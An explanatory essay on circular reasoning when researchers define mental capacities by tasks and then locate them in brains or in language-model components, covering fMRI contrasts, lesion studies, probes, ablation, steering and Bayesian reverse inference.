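# Task-defined psychological categories and circular reasoning in brain mapping and AI interpretability

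## What do researchers do when they say a brain region or a network component has a function?

Cognitive neuroscience is the study of how brains produce mental abilities, such as recognising a face, following a sentence or stopping a movement that has already begun. Much of the work is assigning functions to parts of the brain. Researchers report that one patch of cortex is for faces, or that a set of regions on the left side of the brain is for language. Mechanistic interpretability, a younger branch of AI research, does something similar with language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its researchers look for the parts of a model that handle arithmetic, say, or deception.

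In both fields, the claim tends to have the form "X is for Y". X is a part of the system that researchers identify by its response to a task, which is a fixed arrangement of inputs, instructions and scored outputs that they can give to a person, an animal or a model. Y is a psychological term, such as "face perception" or "planning", for a capacity, meaning an ability or process that the researchers assume the task engages. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) made a well-known claim of this kind in *The Fusiform Face Area*. They scanned people looking at pictures, found an area that was more active for faces than for common objects, and described it in their subtitle as "Specialized for Face Perception".

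When researchers say that a brain region has a function such as face perception, they identify the region from scanner data, but psychologists had the term "face perception" long before there were scanners. Researchers also use the term to choose the experimental task, which is why critics call the reasoning circular.

### Three ways to find a function in a brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, which change where neurons are more active. The scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and produces a reading for each one every few seconds. Since the whole brain is always active, a high reading in one voxel means little by itself, so researchers look at a contrast, the difference in activity between a task condition and a control condition. To find voxels that respond more to faces than to objects, for example, they take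 each voxel's average activity while a person views faces, subtract its average while the same person views objects, and keep the voxels where the difference is reliably above zero.

Subtraction should cancel out whatever the two conditions share, such as light, shapes, attention and lying still in a noisy scanner. The researcher attributes what remains to the one process that only the task condition is supposed to contain. This assumes that a researcher can add one step to a task without changing the others, an assumption known as pure insertion. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016) explain it in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* with an example in which people first watch a series of pictures passively, then watch again and press a button at each new picture. Subtracting the first condition from the second should leave the planning and execution of a button press, provided that having to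 press the button does not also change how people look at the pictures.

A contrast is therefore always relative to its control. *Properties of face localizer activations and their application* found a face area on both sides of the brain when responses to houses were subtracted from responses to faces, but only on the right when responses to objects were subtracted instead. "Face area" is shorthand for "more active for faces than for this particular alternative". To find language regions, *How do functional localizers work?*, a guide from EvLab at MIT, recommends comparing sentences with strings of pronounceable nonwords, which have similar perceptual features but lack the sentences' meaning and structure.

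A functional localizer is a contrast that researchers use to find a brain region in each person so that they can run a different experiment on it. Regions such as the face area sit at different coordinates in different people, so averaging a group of brains blurs them with their neighbours. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, compare the problem to sampling water from the Gulf Stream. The current's course shifts from month to month, so an oceanographer cannot rely on latitude and longitude and has to locate it first, for instance by its temperature.

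Each participant does two tasks in the scanner. The first is a short localizer task. In *Implicit Multisensory Associations Influence Voice Recognition*, one localizer run lasted four and a half minutes and alternated 30-second blocks of faces and objects. Each picture appeared for 450 milliseconds, and participants only had to look. The researcher marks the voxels that pass the contrast and treats them as the region of interest. The second task addresses the study's main question, such as whether the face area responds more to upright faces than to upside-down ones. The researcher then measures activity only in the marked voxels, using data that played no part in marking them. Saxe and colleagues insist on this separation because any random noise that helped a voxel pass the first test would otherwise help it pass the second too.

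Researchers can follow the same localizer scanning procedure and still differ in how much they claim about the region it identifies. Saxe and colleagues point out that the region can serve merely as a landmark, so that two laboratories can be sure they are measuring the same spot. They also defend the stronger claim that some of these regions are candidates for distinct components of the mind.

Imaging shows which brain regions are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. To find that out, neuroscientists have long studied patients with lesions, which are areas of brain damage usually caused by a stroke, an injury or an operation. In a lesion study, researchers give patients a set of tasks and see which ones they fail.

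Suppose that a patient with damage in region A can no longer recognise faces but still names tools without trouble. This pattern, called a dissociation, suggests that region A matters for faces in particular. But telling one face from another may be harder than telling a hammer from a saw, in which case damage almost anywhere would impair face recognition first. Now suppose that a second patient, with damage in region B, recognises faces but cannot name tools. Difficulty cannot explain both patients, because faces would have to be the harder task for the first and the easier task for the second. Neuropsychologists call this combined pattern a double dissociation and take it as evidence that the two tasks rely on at least partly separate mechanisms. Clean cases are rare because stroke damage does not follow the boundaries between brain regions.

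Surgeons can also add activity by passing a small current through electrodes on a patient's cortex. They then note what the patient sees, says or fails to do. This only works where there is an electrode. When *Multi-modal Mapping of the Face Selective Ventral Temporal Cortex* compared face-selective sites from fMRI with electrode recordings in the same patients, it counted only sites within 6 mm of a recording location.

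### What there is to look at in a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). At each position in the text, the model holds a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. These changing numbers are the model's internal activity, the counterpart of neurons firing. The parameters are fixed numbers that the model acquired in training. They determine what activity a given input will produce, somewhat as a brain's wiring does.

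Most layers contain two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In "the keys to the cabinet", for example, an attention head can carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts "is" or "are". The other kind is a block of simple units, called neurons after the biological ones, which process each position separately.

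Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and that attention heads have much the same problem. Many researchers therefore work with features, each of which they treat as standing for one thing. A feature is either a direction in the space of activity (a particular pattern across many neurons) or a unit that a second program has learned to pick out. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, give the Golden Gate Bridge as an example of what a feature can stand for, and gender bias as a more abstract one.

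A circuit is a subset of the model's components, together with the connections between them, that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. A circuit for subject-verb agreement might include some components that find the subject, others that pass along whether it is singular or plural, and others that raise the probability of the matching verb.

Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to look for network components with a function. A researcher can break the network into pieces and try to work out what each one does, or start from a concept, such as truthfulness, and search for pieces that correspond to it. The second method closely resembles the localizer.

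### The same methods inside a network

Interpretability researchers took the probe directly from neuroscience, where it is usually called decoding. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) defines a probe as a simple model that learns from examples the best mapping, F, from X to Y. Here, X is the activity that a set of inputs evokes in the system, and Y is a set of labels for those inputs, which people define without reference to the system. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave language models prompts that named a city, recorded the activity at one position, and trained a probe to predict the city's latitude and longitude from it. They then tested the probe on cities it had not seen. Neuroscientists use the same method when they predict what someone is looking at from the pattern of activity across voxels in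 their brain.

A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from the model's internal activity, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers use interventions, in which they change the activity by removing it, replacing it or adding to it, and observe what happens to the output.

Ablating part of a network corresponds to lesioning part of a brain, and some researchers call it a lesion. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) set to zero the 1% of parameters that mattered most for a language. Other researchers leave the parameters alone and change the activity of units. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that setting a unit's activity to zero may push the model into a state that it never enters in normal use, and its performance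 can then collapse for reasons unrelated to what the unit does. Giving the unit the value it would have had on a slightly different input is less disruptive. Ablating random units provides a useful baseline. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compared the damage from doing this with the damage from ablating the units that a localizer had selected.

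If ablating, or removing, some components ruins a behaviour, they were necessary for it, but other necessary components may have gone unnoticed. To call the components a circuit, researchers also need to show that they are sufficient, so they disable everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives.

Steering is the counterpart of electrical stimulation. Wu and colleagues took the model's average activity on sentences about Paris, subtracted its average activity on neutral sentences, and treated the result as a "Paris" direction. (This is a contrast again, with sentences in place of photographs.) They then added the direction to the model's activity while it processed text that had nothing to do with Paris:

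h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂

Here h is the original vector, ‖h‖ is its length, d̂ is the Paris direction scaled to length one, and c is the size of the push as a fraction of ‖h‖. They measured how much the push changed the log-probability of words for Paris relative to words for Tokyo.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, carried over nearly the whole sequence from brain mapping. They sorted 46 tasks into four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning), each of which neuroscientists associate with its own network in the human brain. For every task they wrote minimal pairs, inputs that differ in one respect and call for different continuations, such as "the key" and "the keys", or 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Next they gave each neuron a score:

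score = (difference in the neuron's activity between the two inputs) × (gradient of the gap between the two answers)

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for one answer over the other changes as the neuron's activity changes. The product therefore estimates how much the output would shift if the neuron took its value from the other input. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons, replaced their activity with values from the alternative input, and measured the model's accuracy on the other 45 tasks. This design resembles a test for double dissociation, a pattern neuropsychologists look for in pairs of patients. Here, the pattern would be that ablating the neurons for a grammar task impairs grammar but not physical reasoning, while ablating the neurons for a physical reasoning task does the reverse.

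### Three kinds of description

A researcher might find a unit in a language model that has high activity at the end of the first line when the model is writing a rhyming couplet. "This unit is active" describes a physical state of the system, which anyone with access to the unit's activation values can confirm.

The researcher then switches the unit off, runs the model on a few hundred couplets, and counts how often the second line still rhymes. If the count drops, the researcher can say that the unit raises the probability of a rhyming word. This describes the system's behaviour, and a second researcher could check it from inputs and outputs without holding any view about machine minds.

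"It plans" is a psychological description. It attributes a capacity to the system, which goes beyond what the couplets themselves contain. On most understandings, planning means settling on a goal in advance and choosing the steps that lead to it.

The same division applies to brains. "The signal in this voxel went up" is a physical description. "People with damage to this region fail to recognise faces but can still name tools" is a behavioural one, and "this region is for face perception" is a psychological one. The division also applies to the names of tasks. In a standard memory experiment, people see a short list of items and then say whether a further item was on it. Poldrack and Yarkoni observe that a researcher who calls this the "Sternberg item recognition task" has described a procedure, while one who calls it a "working memory task" has made the theoretical claim that the procedure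 isolates a mental process called working memory.

The three kinds of description are easy to confuse with the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which cover what a system computes, the steps it follows, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. But a psychological word can appear at any of Marr's levels. When He and colleagues apply his scheme to deception in AI systems, they ask what function the deceptive behaviour has, what algorithm underlies it, and which circuits implement that algorithm. The question about circuits concerns hardware, but it still identifies those circuits by their role in deception.

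Researchers get from a physical description of a part to a behavioural one by intervening and counting the effects, which is laborious but uncontroversial. Before they write a psychological description, such as "it plans" or "this region is for face perception", they have set a task, run a contrast or a probe, perhaps performed an ablation, and decided what to call the result. It is harder to say which of these steps, if any, justifies the move from what a part does to the capacity it is for.

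## Why is it circular to define mental capacities by tasks and then locate them in the brain?

Researchers who use a task to study a mental capacity have to assume that the task engages the capacity, and they cannot check this by observing the capacity directly. When psychologists disagree about what a task measures, they often look to the brain for an answer.

Francken, Slors and Craver (2022) argue in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* that brain data alone cannot settle such disagreements. A mechanism is the set of parts, activities and organisation that produce a behaviour or capacity. To say that two tasks use the same mechanism, a researcher already needs a view about which capacities exist and which tasks engage them. Francken and colleagues call this mutual dependence the cycle of kinds. In philosophy, a kind is a category that groups things by a real similarity.

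### Two tasks for one capacity

Response inhibition is the ability to hold back an action one has begun to prepare, and the standard test of it is the stop-signal task. A participant might have to press a key whenever a face appears, unless a stop signal follows. Most trials have no signal, so pressing becomes a habit. On the rest, the signal comes a fraction of a second after the face, and the later it comes, the more often people press anyway.

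A successful stop produces no key press to time, so researchers have to estimate how long stopping takes. They model the task as a race between a "go" process, which the face triggers, and a "stop" process, which the signal triggers. The person presses the key only if the go process finishes first. Suppose that a person usually presses the key 500 milliseconds after the face, and that when the signal comes at 250 milliseconds, they fail to stop half the time. Each process then finishes first half the time, so the stop process must also take until about 500 milliseconds after the face, which is 250 milliseconds after the signal. Researchers call this 250-millisecond delay the stop-signal reaction time. They take a short one as a sign of good response inhibition and a long one as a sign of impulsivity. They have used versions of the task on monkeys, rats and sheep as well as people.

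The 250 milliseconds are inferred from the key presses, not observed, and the inference holds only if the two processes race without affecting each other. In 2020, Bissett, Jones, Poldrack and Logan, whom Francken and colleagues cite, reported "severe and pervasive violations" of this independence. Francken and colleagues use "task model" for the whole set of assumptions about how a stimulus engages a capacity and how the capacity produces the response.

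The Simon task is also supposed to measure response inhibition. A participant might press a left-hand button for a red square and a right-hand button for a green one, wherever on the screen the square appears. People respond more slowly to a red square when it appears on the right than when it appears on the left. According to the usual task model, they automatically start preparing a press on the square's side and then have to interrupt it. But one could also describe the task as a test of decision making or response selection, which would also predict slower presses because two possible responses compete and it takes time to settle on one.

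Researchers have to justify the claim that a task measures the capacity they use it to study, which Francken and colleagues call the operationalization problem. A full justification would need evidence, independent of performance on the task, that the capacity was at work, and researchers rarely have any. Adding tasks helps less than one might expect. Agreement between the stop-signal task and the Simon task is reassuring only to someone who has already decided that both measure response inhibition, because people who do well on both may simply be more alert, or keener to please the experimenter. Psychologists have long discussed this problem under the name of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a measure as a measure of the capacity it is named after. Francken and colleagues think that the judgement that the two tasks are similar remains mostly intuitive, and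 that it rests partly on the feeling that both take a distinctive kind of effort.

One drastic way to avoid the circularity comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who proposed in the 1920s that scientific concepts be defined by the operations that measure them. On the strictest reading, response inhibition would be whatever the stop-signal task measures, so the link between task and capacity would need no justification. But stop-signal inhibition and Simon inhibition would then be two different capacities by definition, and neither could be involved when somebody decides to go home after two glasses of wine. Few psychologists accept this, since they study response inhibition largely because they think it matters outside the laboratory.

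### How alike do two mechanisms have to be?

If two tasks share a capacity, the mechanism for that capacity should be at work in both, and neuroscientists can look for it. Francken and colleagues call this strategy mechanistic anchoring. Researchers group two tasks together if they find the same neural mechanism behind both, and separate them if they find different ones. This has had some apparent successes. For example, memorising a list of words and recalling a childhood experience both count as tests of remembering, but they activate partly different brain regions, which suggests that "remembering" covers more than one capacity.

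In an invented example, a laboratory scans people doing the stop-signal and Simon tasks. One patch of frontal cortex is more active when people stop than when they go. The same patch is more active on Simon trials where the square appears on the side opposite the correct response than on trials where it appears on the same side. The two tasks therefore seem to share a mechanism.

But no two instances of a mechanism are identical, cell for cell, even in the same person from one moment to the next, so calling two of them the same means ignoring some differences. Described coarsely, the frontal patch suppresses a movement under preparation in both tasks. Described in more detail, it might suppress every muscle in the stop-signal task, leaving the person still, but only one hand in the Simon task, letting the other move. Both descriptions are true, so whether we count one mechanism or two depends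 on how much detail we include.

The abstraction problem is that researchers can't choose a level of detail without deciding which capacity the mechanism is meant to explain, because that capacity determines which differences are relevant. For example, whether suppression reaches one hand or both hardly matters if the capacity is "withholding a prepared action", but it is decisive if there are two capacities, "halting all movement" and "choosing between competing responses". The reasoning is circular because the laboratory scanned people to find out whether there was one capacity or two.

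Francken and colleagues make this point with an example from vision rather than the stop-signal task. Researchers have two proposals about how people use expectations to make out a picture in visual noise. One is that higher brain regions damp down the expected part of the incoming signal, so that only the surprising part goes further. The other is that they strengthen the expected part, so that it wins out over the alternatives. These count as one mechanism if we say only that prediction aids perception, but in detail they are nearly opposites. Francken and colleagues also borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Lodestones, ceramic magnets and electromagnets all attract iron, so they belong together by their behaviour, but each becomes magnetic in a different way.

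A useful grouping of mechanisms has to respect real causal differences, and some groupings don't. But several can meet this requirement, and a researcher chooses among them according to what needs explaining.

### Where does a mechanism end?

To stop at a signal, a person has to see it, remember what it means, be awake and have a supply of blood to the brain. The blood supply is presumably not part of the mechanism for response inhibition, but it is less obvious whether seeing the signal is. Francken and colleagues call this the boundary problem. They raise it for magnets too, asking whether an electromagnet's power source is part of the magnet or a background condition it needs to work.

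Neuroscientists usually deal with the boundary problem by choosing a contrast, often without noticing. In the imaginary experiment, the researchers compared trials on which people stopped with trials on which they went. The go trials had no signal, so subtracting them leaves in any activity that comes from noticing the signal. If the researchers had instead used trials on which the signal appeared but people had been told to ignore it, much of that activity would have cancelled out. The choice between these controls depends on whether noticing the signal is part of response inhibition or only comes before it. Researchers make a similar choice in lesion studies, where they count a region as part of the mechanism if damage to it lowers performance on a measure they have chosen.

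The choice of control can change whether the two tasks appear to share a mechanism. Suppose the frontal patch responds to any unexpected event that calls for attention. If the control is go trials, the patch appears on the stop-signal map. It also appears on the Simon map, since a square on the wrong side is unexpected too, so the researchers report a shared mechanism for response inhibition. If the control is ignored signals, the patch might not appear on the stop-signal map, and the researchers would lose that evidence for a shared mechanism. They could defend either control, but only by saying what they take response inhibition to be and what they think the stop-signal task demands of people. They are using mechanisms to learn whether the two tasks share a capacity, but they need assumptions about the capacity and the tasks to identify those mechanisms.

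Because of this circularity, the scans support the claim of a shared capacity less independently than they seem to, though the claim may still be true. If two tasks produce separate patterns of activity under every sensible control and at every sensible level of detail, the researcher's choices hardly affect the conclusion, and splitting the capacity is reasonable. The problem is worst where the overlap is partial and the label is broad, as with "response inhibition". Francken and colleagues themselves deny that the circle is vicious, arguing that researchers can replace their original tasks with better ones.

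### The charge against subtraction

Critics were already calling brain mapping circular in the 1990s. In *Functional Neuroimages Fail to Discover Pieces of Mind*, Van Orden and Paap (1997) directed the charge at positron emission tomography (PET), which is older than fMRI and tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer. They argued that researchers who subtract one PET image from another can justifiably infer a mental component "after the fact" only if the mind consists of separate components "before the fact". The components must also be strictly feed-forward, meaning that each passes its result to the next and receives nothing back. Researchers also need a true theory of which components each task uses to know which control task to subtract. Van Orden and Paap thought that none of these conditions was likely to hold.

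A WVAS (2012) commentary drawing on their paper shows how pure insertion could fail when researchers subtract brain activity recorded while people look at words from activity recorded while they judge whether words rhyme. People hear a sound more easily when they expect it, so someone listening for a rhyme may well perceive the words differently from someone who isn't. The subtraction would then leave some perceptual activity, which the researcher would attribute to judging rhymes.

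The circularity is easy to miss because subtracting the brain activity recorded during one task from the activity recorded during another nearly always leaves a difference somewhere. A map of "rhyme judgement" will therefore appear whether or not the mind has a component that judges rhymes, so the map cannot be evidence that it has one.

Researchers can test pure insertion, the assumption that adding a mental process to a task leaves the other processes unchanged. In one PET experiment, people did a task that required them to use the meanings of words and a control task about letters. They did each task three times, answering once by clicking a mouse, once by speaking and once silently in their heads. If processing meaning is separate from giving an answer, subtracting the letter task from the meaning task should produce the same map all three times. The three maps differed, and the differences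 were statistically significant. This shows that a result can count against subtraction, which helps defend the method against the charge of circularity, but it also weakens the method because the assumption failed.

The psychologist Saul Sternberg, who devised the item recognition task, prefers a method that doesn't use subtraction. *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (Sternberg, 2003) treats two processes as separate if an experimenter can change each without changing the other. A simple version of this test uses reaction times. Suppose blurring the test item slows people by 50 milliseconds and lengthening the list they have to remember slows them by 100. If doing both slows them by 150, the delays add up, as they would if one process dealt with the blur and another with the list. If doing both slows them by 220, the two manipulations probably affect a common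 process. Henson (2011) points out that Sternberg mainly asks what pattern of data modules would produce, and takes up the reverse question of what we can infer about the number of modules from a pattern of data. These are different questions because delays might add up for some other reason.

Both tests address a real weakness in subtraction, and a researcher who runs them no longer just assumes that the components exist. But the tests can show only whether two processes are separate, not what to call them. If list length affects a process that blurring does not affect, the researcher still needs a reason to call that process working memory, and that reason is again a view about what the task requires.

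### The charge against double dissociation

In "What Do Double Dissociations Prove?" (2001), Van Orden, Pennington and Stone argued that the search for double dissociations between patients, which seem to offer firmer evidence than subtraction, takes separate components, or modules, for granted. "Pure" cases are rare, so researchers need criteria for identifying them, and those criteria depend on which modules the researchers believe exist. A patient who fits the theory counts as confirmation, while one who does not can be set aside as impure or used as a reason to add another module. Van Orden and his colleagues traced this pattern through the literature on reading disorders and concluded that the lists of criteria and modules keep growing without end.

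The neuropsychologist Elkhonon Goldberg had made a related criticism a few years earlier in *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*. He argued that strong dissociations are rare and may be statistical flukes, while weak ones are far more common and suggest that functions blend gradually into one another across the cortex. Researchers who study only the most extreme patients will conclude that the brain is made of separate parts.

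Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, gives the most careful reply. He argues that neuropsychologists treat double dissociation like any other scientific evidence, rather than as proof, and ask which available theory explains it best. A dissociation can even count against a theory that everyone holds. In the 1960s, the dominant model of memory had new information passing through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory. The patient HM fitted this model well. After an operation that removed tissue from both temporal lobes, he could still repeat six digits in order but could not store new events. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice studied a patient, KF, who had suffered a head injury. When KF heard two digits he could recall only the first, yet he learned new word pairs as well as anyone. According to the model, his poor short-term memory should have ruined his long-term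 memory too, and Shallice's first response on hearing about KF was that such a case was "theoretically impossible". The finding moved support towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

So the data can surprise the people who collect them, which would be odd if the reasoning were circular all the way through. However, KF's case replaced one modular model with another. Both models have a short-term store and a long-term store, and his results bear on how the stores are connected rather than on whether the mind has stores at all. That broader assumption needs rivals to compete with, and researchers have supplied several:

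- Shallice himself pointed out that damage to different parts of the visual field produces a double dissociation. One patient sees well at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and not at 15, and another patient does the reverse. Nobody thinks that there is a module for each angle, because the visual field is continuous.
- Ganis, in *Can double dissociation uncover the modularity of cognitive processes?*, showed that systems with no modules whatever can produce double dissociations.
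- Chater and Ganis, in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, started from a simple electrical system whose modules they knew, damaged it systematically, and argued that double dissociations in a modular system will typically not reveal what the modules are.
- Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, considers two abilities that share nearly all their machinery, such as throwing a javelin and putting a shot. An injury to the little that is peculiar to each would be enough to dissociate them.
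- McClelland and Lupyan (2003), in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, make a similar point about disorders of development, where different anomalies can produce contrasting deficits in a single system.

Davies, following Shallice, qualifies the argument that difficulty cannot explain a double dissociation. Suppose one system handles both recognising faces and naming tools. As damage increases, face recognition holds up at first and then collapses, while tool naming declines steadily. A patient with moderate damage might score 95 per cent on faces and 70 on tools, and a patient with severe damage 5 per cent on faces and 20 on tools. Each patient is better at a different task, as in a double dissociation, but damage to a single system explains both results. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the patients with each other on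 each task. The first patient must do better than the second on faces and worse on tools, whereas in this example the first does better on both.

Davies accepts that double dissociations have many possible explanations, and claims only that they can support one theory over another. That seems right, and it limits the charge of circularity to researchers who infer two modules directly from a double dissociation. But it doesn't solve the operationalization problem. Shallice and Warrington could describe KF as having poor short-term memory because psychologists already accepted repeating digits as the test of short-term memory. If psychologists had regarded it as a test of something else, such as retaining speech sounds, the same scores would have had little bearing on the dominant model.

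### The charge against localization

Hardcastle and Stewart (2002), in *What Do Brain Data Really Show?*, extend the complaint to single-cell recordings, imaging and studies of brain damage, though they describe a bias rather than circular reasoning. All these methods favor the idea that different brain areas do different things, which goes back to Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology. Many neuroscientists had come to suspect that the brain is a distributed system in which every part does several jobs, but this is much harder to test with the standard experiments. A researcher who looks for the place where two conditions differ most will find one even if the work is distributed across many areas.

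Some of the oldest evidence shows that standard brain-mapping methods can also find that a capacity is not localized. In work from 1930 that Davies describes, Karl Lashley damaged different parts of the cortex in rats that had learned various tasks. The rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only if he damaged one area at the back of the brain. But they lost the habit of running a maze if he destroyed that area or any other of the same size. Using the same method, Lashley therefore located one habit in a small area and found the other spread over the whole cortex.

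Lashley's results also depended on which maze he used. Damage to more than 15 per cent of the cortex, wherever it occurred, seriously disturbed a rat's performance in a complex maze, but rats retained the habit of running a simpler maze after damage to as much as half of the cortex. A researcher who wanted to know how widely "maze learning" is spread through the rat's brain would get a different answer from each maze, and would have to decide which maze was the better test. A laboratory can correct for the bias Hardcastle and Stewart describe, which comes from habit and equipment, but choosing between mazes requires a view about what maze learning is.

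### Double dipping is a different fault

Neuroscientists also use "circular" for a statistical mistake called double dipping, in which a researcher selects a result from a set of data and then uses the same data to test it or measure its size. Kriegeskorte and colleagues prominently warned about it in 2009. That same year, Vul, Pashler and colleagues accused many social neuroscience studies of double dipping, citing their suspiciously high correlations between brain activity and measures of personality or emotion. The accusation caused a public row, and Discover Magazine's *The Pugnacious Paper That Aims to Turn Neuroscience on Its Head* reported that the social neuroscientist Matthew Lieberman was about to publish a formal rebuttal.

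The mistake is easiest to see in data that contain nothing but noise. Suppose that a researcher scans 20 people while they look at faces and objects, and measures 10,000 voxels, none of which responds more to faces than to objects. The researcher tests every voxel for a stronger response to faces and keeps those with p < 0.001, meaning that noise alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tries. There are 10,000 tries, so the expected number of survivors is

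10,000 × 0.001 = 10

These ten voxels will all appear to have a large effect, because a small one would not have passed. With 20 people, a voxel needs a t-value of about 3.58, which corresponds to an average difference of

3.58 / √20 ≈ 0.8

standard deviations, a size that psychologists conventionally call large. If the researcher now draws a graph of the ten voxels from the same scans, it will show an impressive preference for faces.

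Now the researcher scans 20 new people and looks at the same ten voxels. The average difference falls to about zero. Each voxel has one chance in a thousand of passing again, so the chance that any of the ten passes is about 1 per cent.

The same applies to correlations. If 16 people fill in a personality questionnaire and the researcher keeps only the voxels whose activity correlates with their scores at p < 0.001, each of those voxels must have a correlation of at least about 0.7 in that sample. Their average correlation will therefore be above 0.7 even if the true correlation is zero everywhere.

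Researchers can avoid double dipping by using separate data to select voxels and to measure them, as Saxe and colleagues insist for functional localizers. The error does not depend on psychological labels, since a researcher could make it while comparing red light with green, with no mental capacity in question. A laboratory can also avoid it completely and remain inside the cycle of kinds. Suppose the researchers in the imaginary experiment scan new people, and the frontal patch again responds in both the stop-signal task and the Simon task. They can now be confident that the overlap is not a fluke, but they still do not know whether the patch inhibits responses or reacts to unexpected events. They could not find out by scanning another thousand people on the same two tasks with the same controls.

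## How well do psychological categories match what brain regions do?

Researchers mapping the brain usually start with a psychological capacity and look for the regions involved in it. In a reverse inference, a researcher sees an active region and concludes that the person was using the capacity linked with it. This inference would be safe if each region served only one capacity.

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of such reasoning. In one of his examples, people playing an economic game could punish players who had cheated. Effective punishment activated part of the striatum, a deep brain structure associated with reward, and the experimenters inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team found that the striatum was more active in rats when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and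 concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

A reverse inference from brain activity to a mental process is not deductively valid. Even if reward always activates the striatum, other things may activate it too. But striatal activity might still be evidence of reward, and Poldrack used Bayes' rule to work out how much evidence a reverse inference provides.

### Working out a reverse inference

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person engaged a process, given that a region was active:

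P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / [P(active | process) × P(process) + P(active | no process) × P(no process)]

P(process) is the prior, the probability that the researcher would have given before seeing the scan. Suppose that a region is active in 40% of the studies that engage the process and in 20% of those that do not. A researcher who starts with an even prior ends up at

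(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.67

and one who starts with a prior of 10% ends up at

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.18

So the second researcher should still think that the process was probably absent. The scan multiplies the odds by the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the two rates, here 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. By convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. Low priors are common because researchers tend to use reverse inference for processes that their task did not directly manipulate, often to explain unexpected activity.

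Poldrack then used BrainMap, a database of published imaging results that held 3,222 experimental comparisons at the time, to calculate a Bayes factor for how strongly activity in Broca's area indicates that someone is using language. Broca's area is a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with speech.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
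| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.3. Activity there would raise the probability that a comparison involves language from 50% to 69%, or from 10% to about 20%. This is weak evidence, even though the region is one of the most famous language areas in the brain. More than half of the comparisons that activated it were not about language.

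Part of the weakness comes from the size of the region. Poldrack first counted any activity inside a cube 20 mm wide. The Bayes factor rose to 4.5 when he shrank the cube to 4 mm and fell to 1.7 when he enlarged it to 40 mm. Broca's area is bigger than the 20 mm cube, so a researcher who reports only that "Broca's area was active" may be lumping together neighbouring patches of cortex that do different things.

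### The labels inside the formula

The two rates in the formula depend on how people sorted the studies. BrainMap's coders classified each comparison by the kind of behaviour it concerned, so the 19% is the rate of activity in comparisons they labelled "language".

Mistakes in the labels change the answer. Suppose that a region is active in 40% of studies where people really use a process and 10% of those where they do not. Suppose also that a third of the studies labelled as not engaging the process do engage it, perhaps because people silently name the pictures they see. The researcher will then find activity in

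(1/3 × 0.4) + (2/3 × 0.1) = 0.2

of the supposedly process-free studies, and calculate a Bayes factor of 2 when the true one is 4. To correct the figure, they would have to know which tasks engage the process, which is the operationalization problem again. The same assumption enters through the prior, since Poldrack points out that it is really the probability of the process given the task that people were doing.

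Reverse inference from behaviour has the same weakness. Poldrack and Yarkoni give the example of reaction times. People respond more slowly when a memory task becomes harder, and psychologists readily attribute the delay to working memory. People also respond more slowly when the pictures are smaller, but few psychologists would say that small pictures burden working memory. They interpret the same delay differently because of what they already believe about the two tasks.

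### One region under several names

In 2000, Cohen and colleagues found that a patch towards the back of the left fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, was more active when people looked at words than when they looked at checkerboards. They described its function as identifying the visual forms of words. Once the patch had this label, another laboratory could treat activity there as a sign that its own task involved recognising words.

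But in 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston drew together studies in which the patch also responded to other material, including to pictures and to words read by touch. They proposed that the patch performs a single operation, sensorimotor integration, which all of these tasks require.

The new label accounts for more of the data but is much less specific. Many parts of the brain help to connect what a person senses with what they do, so "sensorimotor integration" hardly distinguishes this patch from the others. A researcher could look for a label in between, but would then have to choose a level of detail, which is the abstraction problem. The case against using the patch's activity as a marker of word recognition is more straightforward. If pictures and touch also activate the patch, its activity is poor evidence that someone is recognising a printed word.

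Researchers have given even more labels to the anterior insula, which lies in a fold at the side of the brain. Poldrack and Yarkoni cite studies that implicate it in pain, awareness of the body, noticing errors, sustained attention, processing speech sounds, empathy and working memory. In 2013, Chang and colleagues examined it with Neurosynth, a program that had extracted activation coordinates and psychological terms from thousands of published papers. Nearly every kind of task activated the region. When they asked instead which terms its activity best predicted, task switching and response inhibition ranked near the top. They suggested that it supports some basic process that all complex, goal-directed tasks require. That would explain the many labels, though the analysis still relied on the terms researchers chose for their own tasks.

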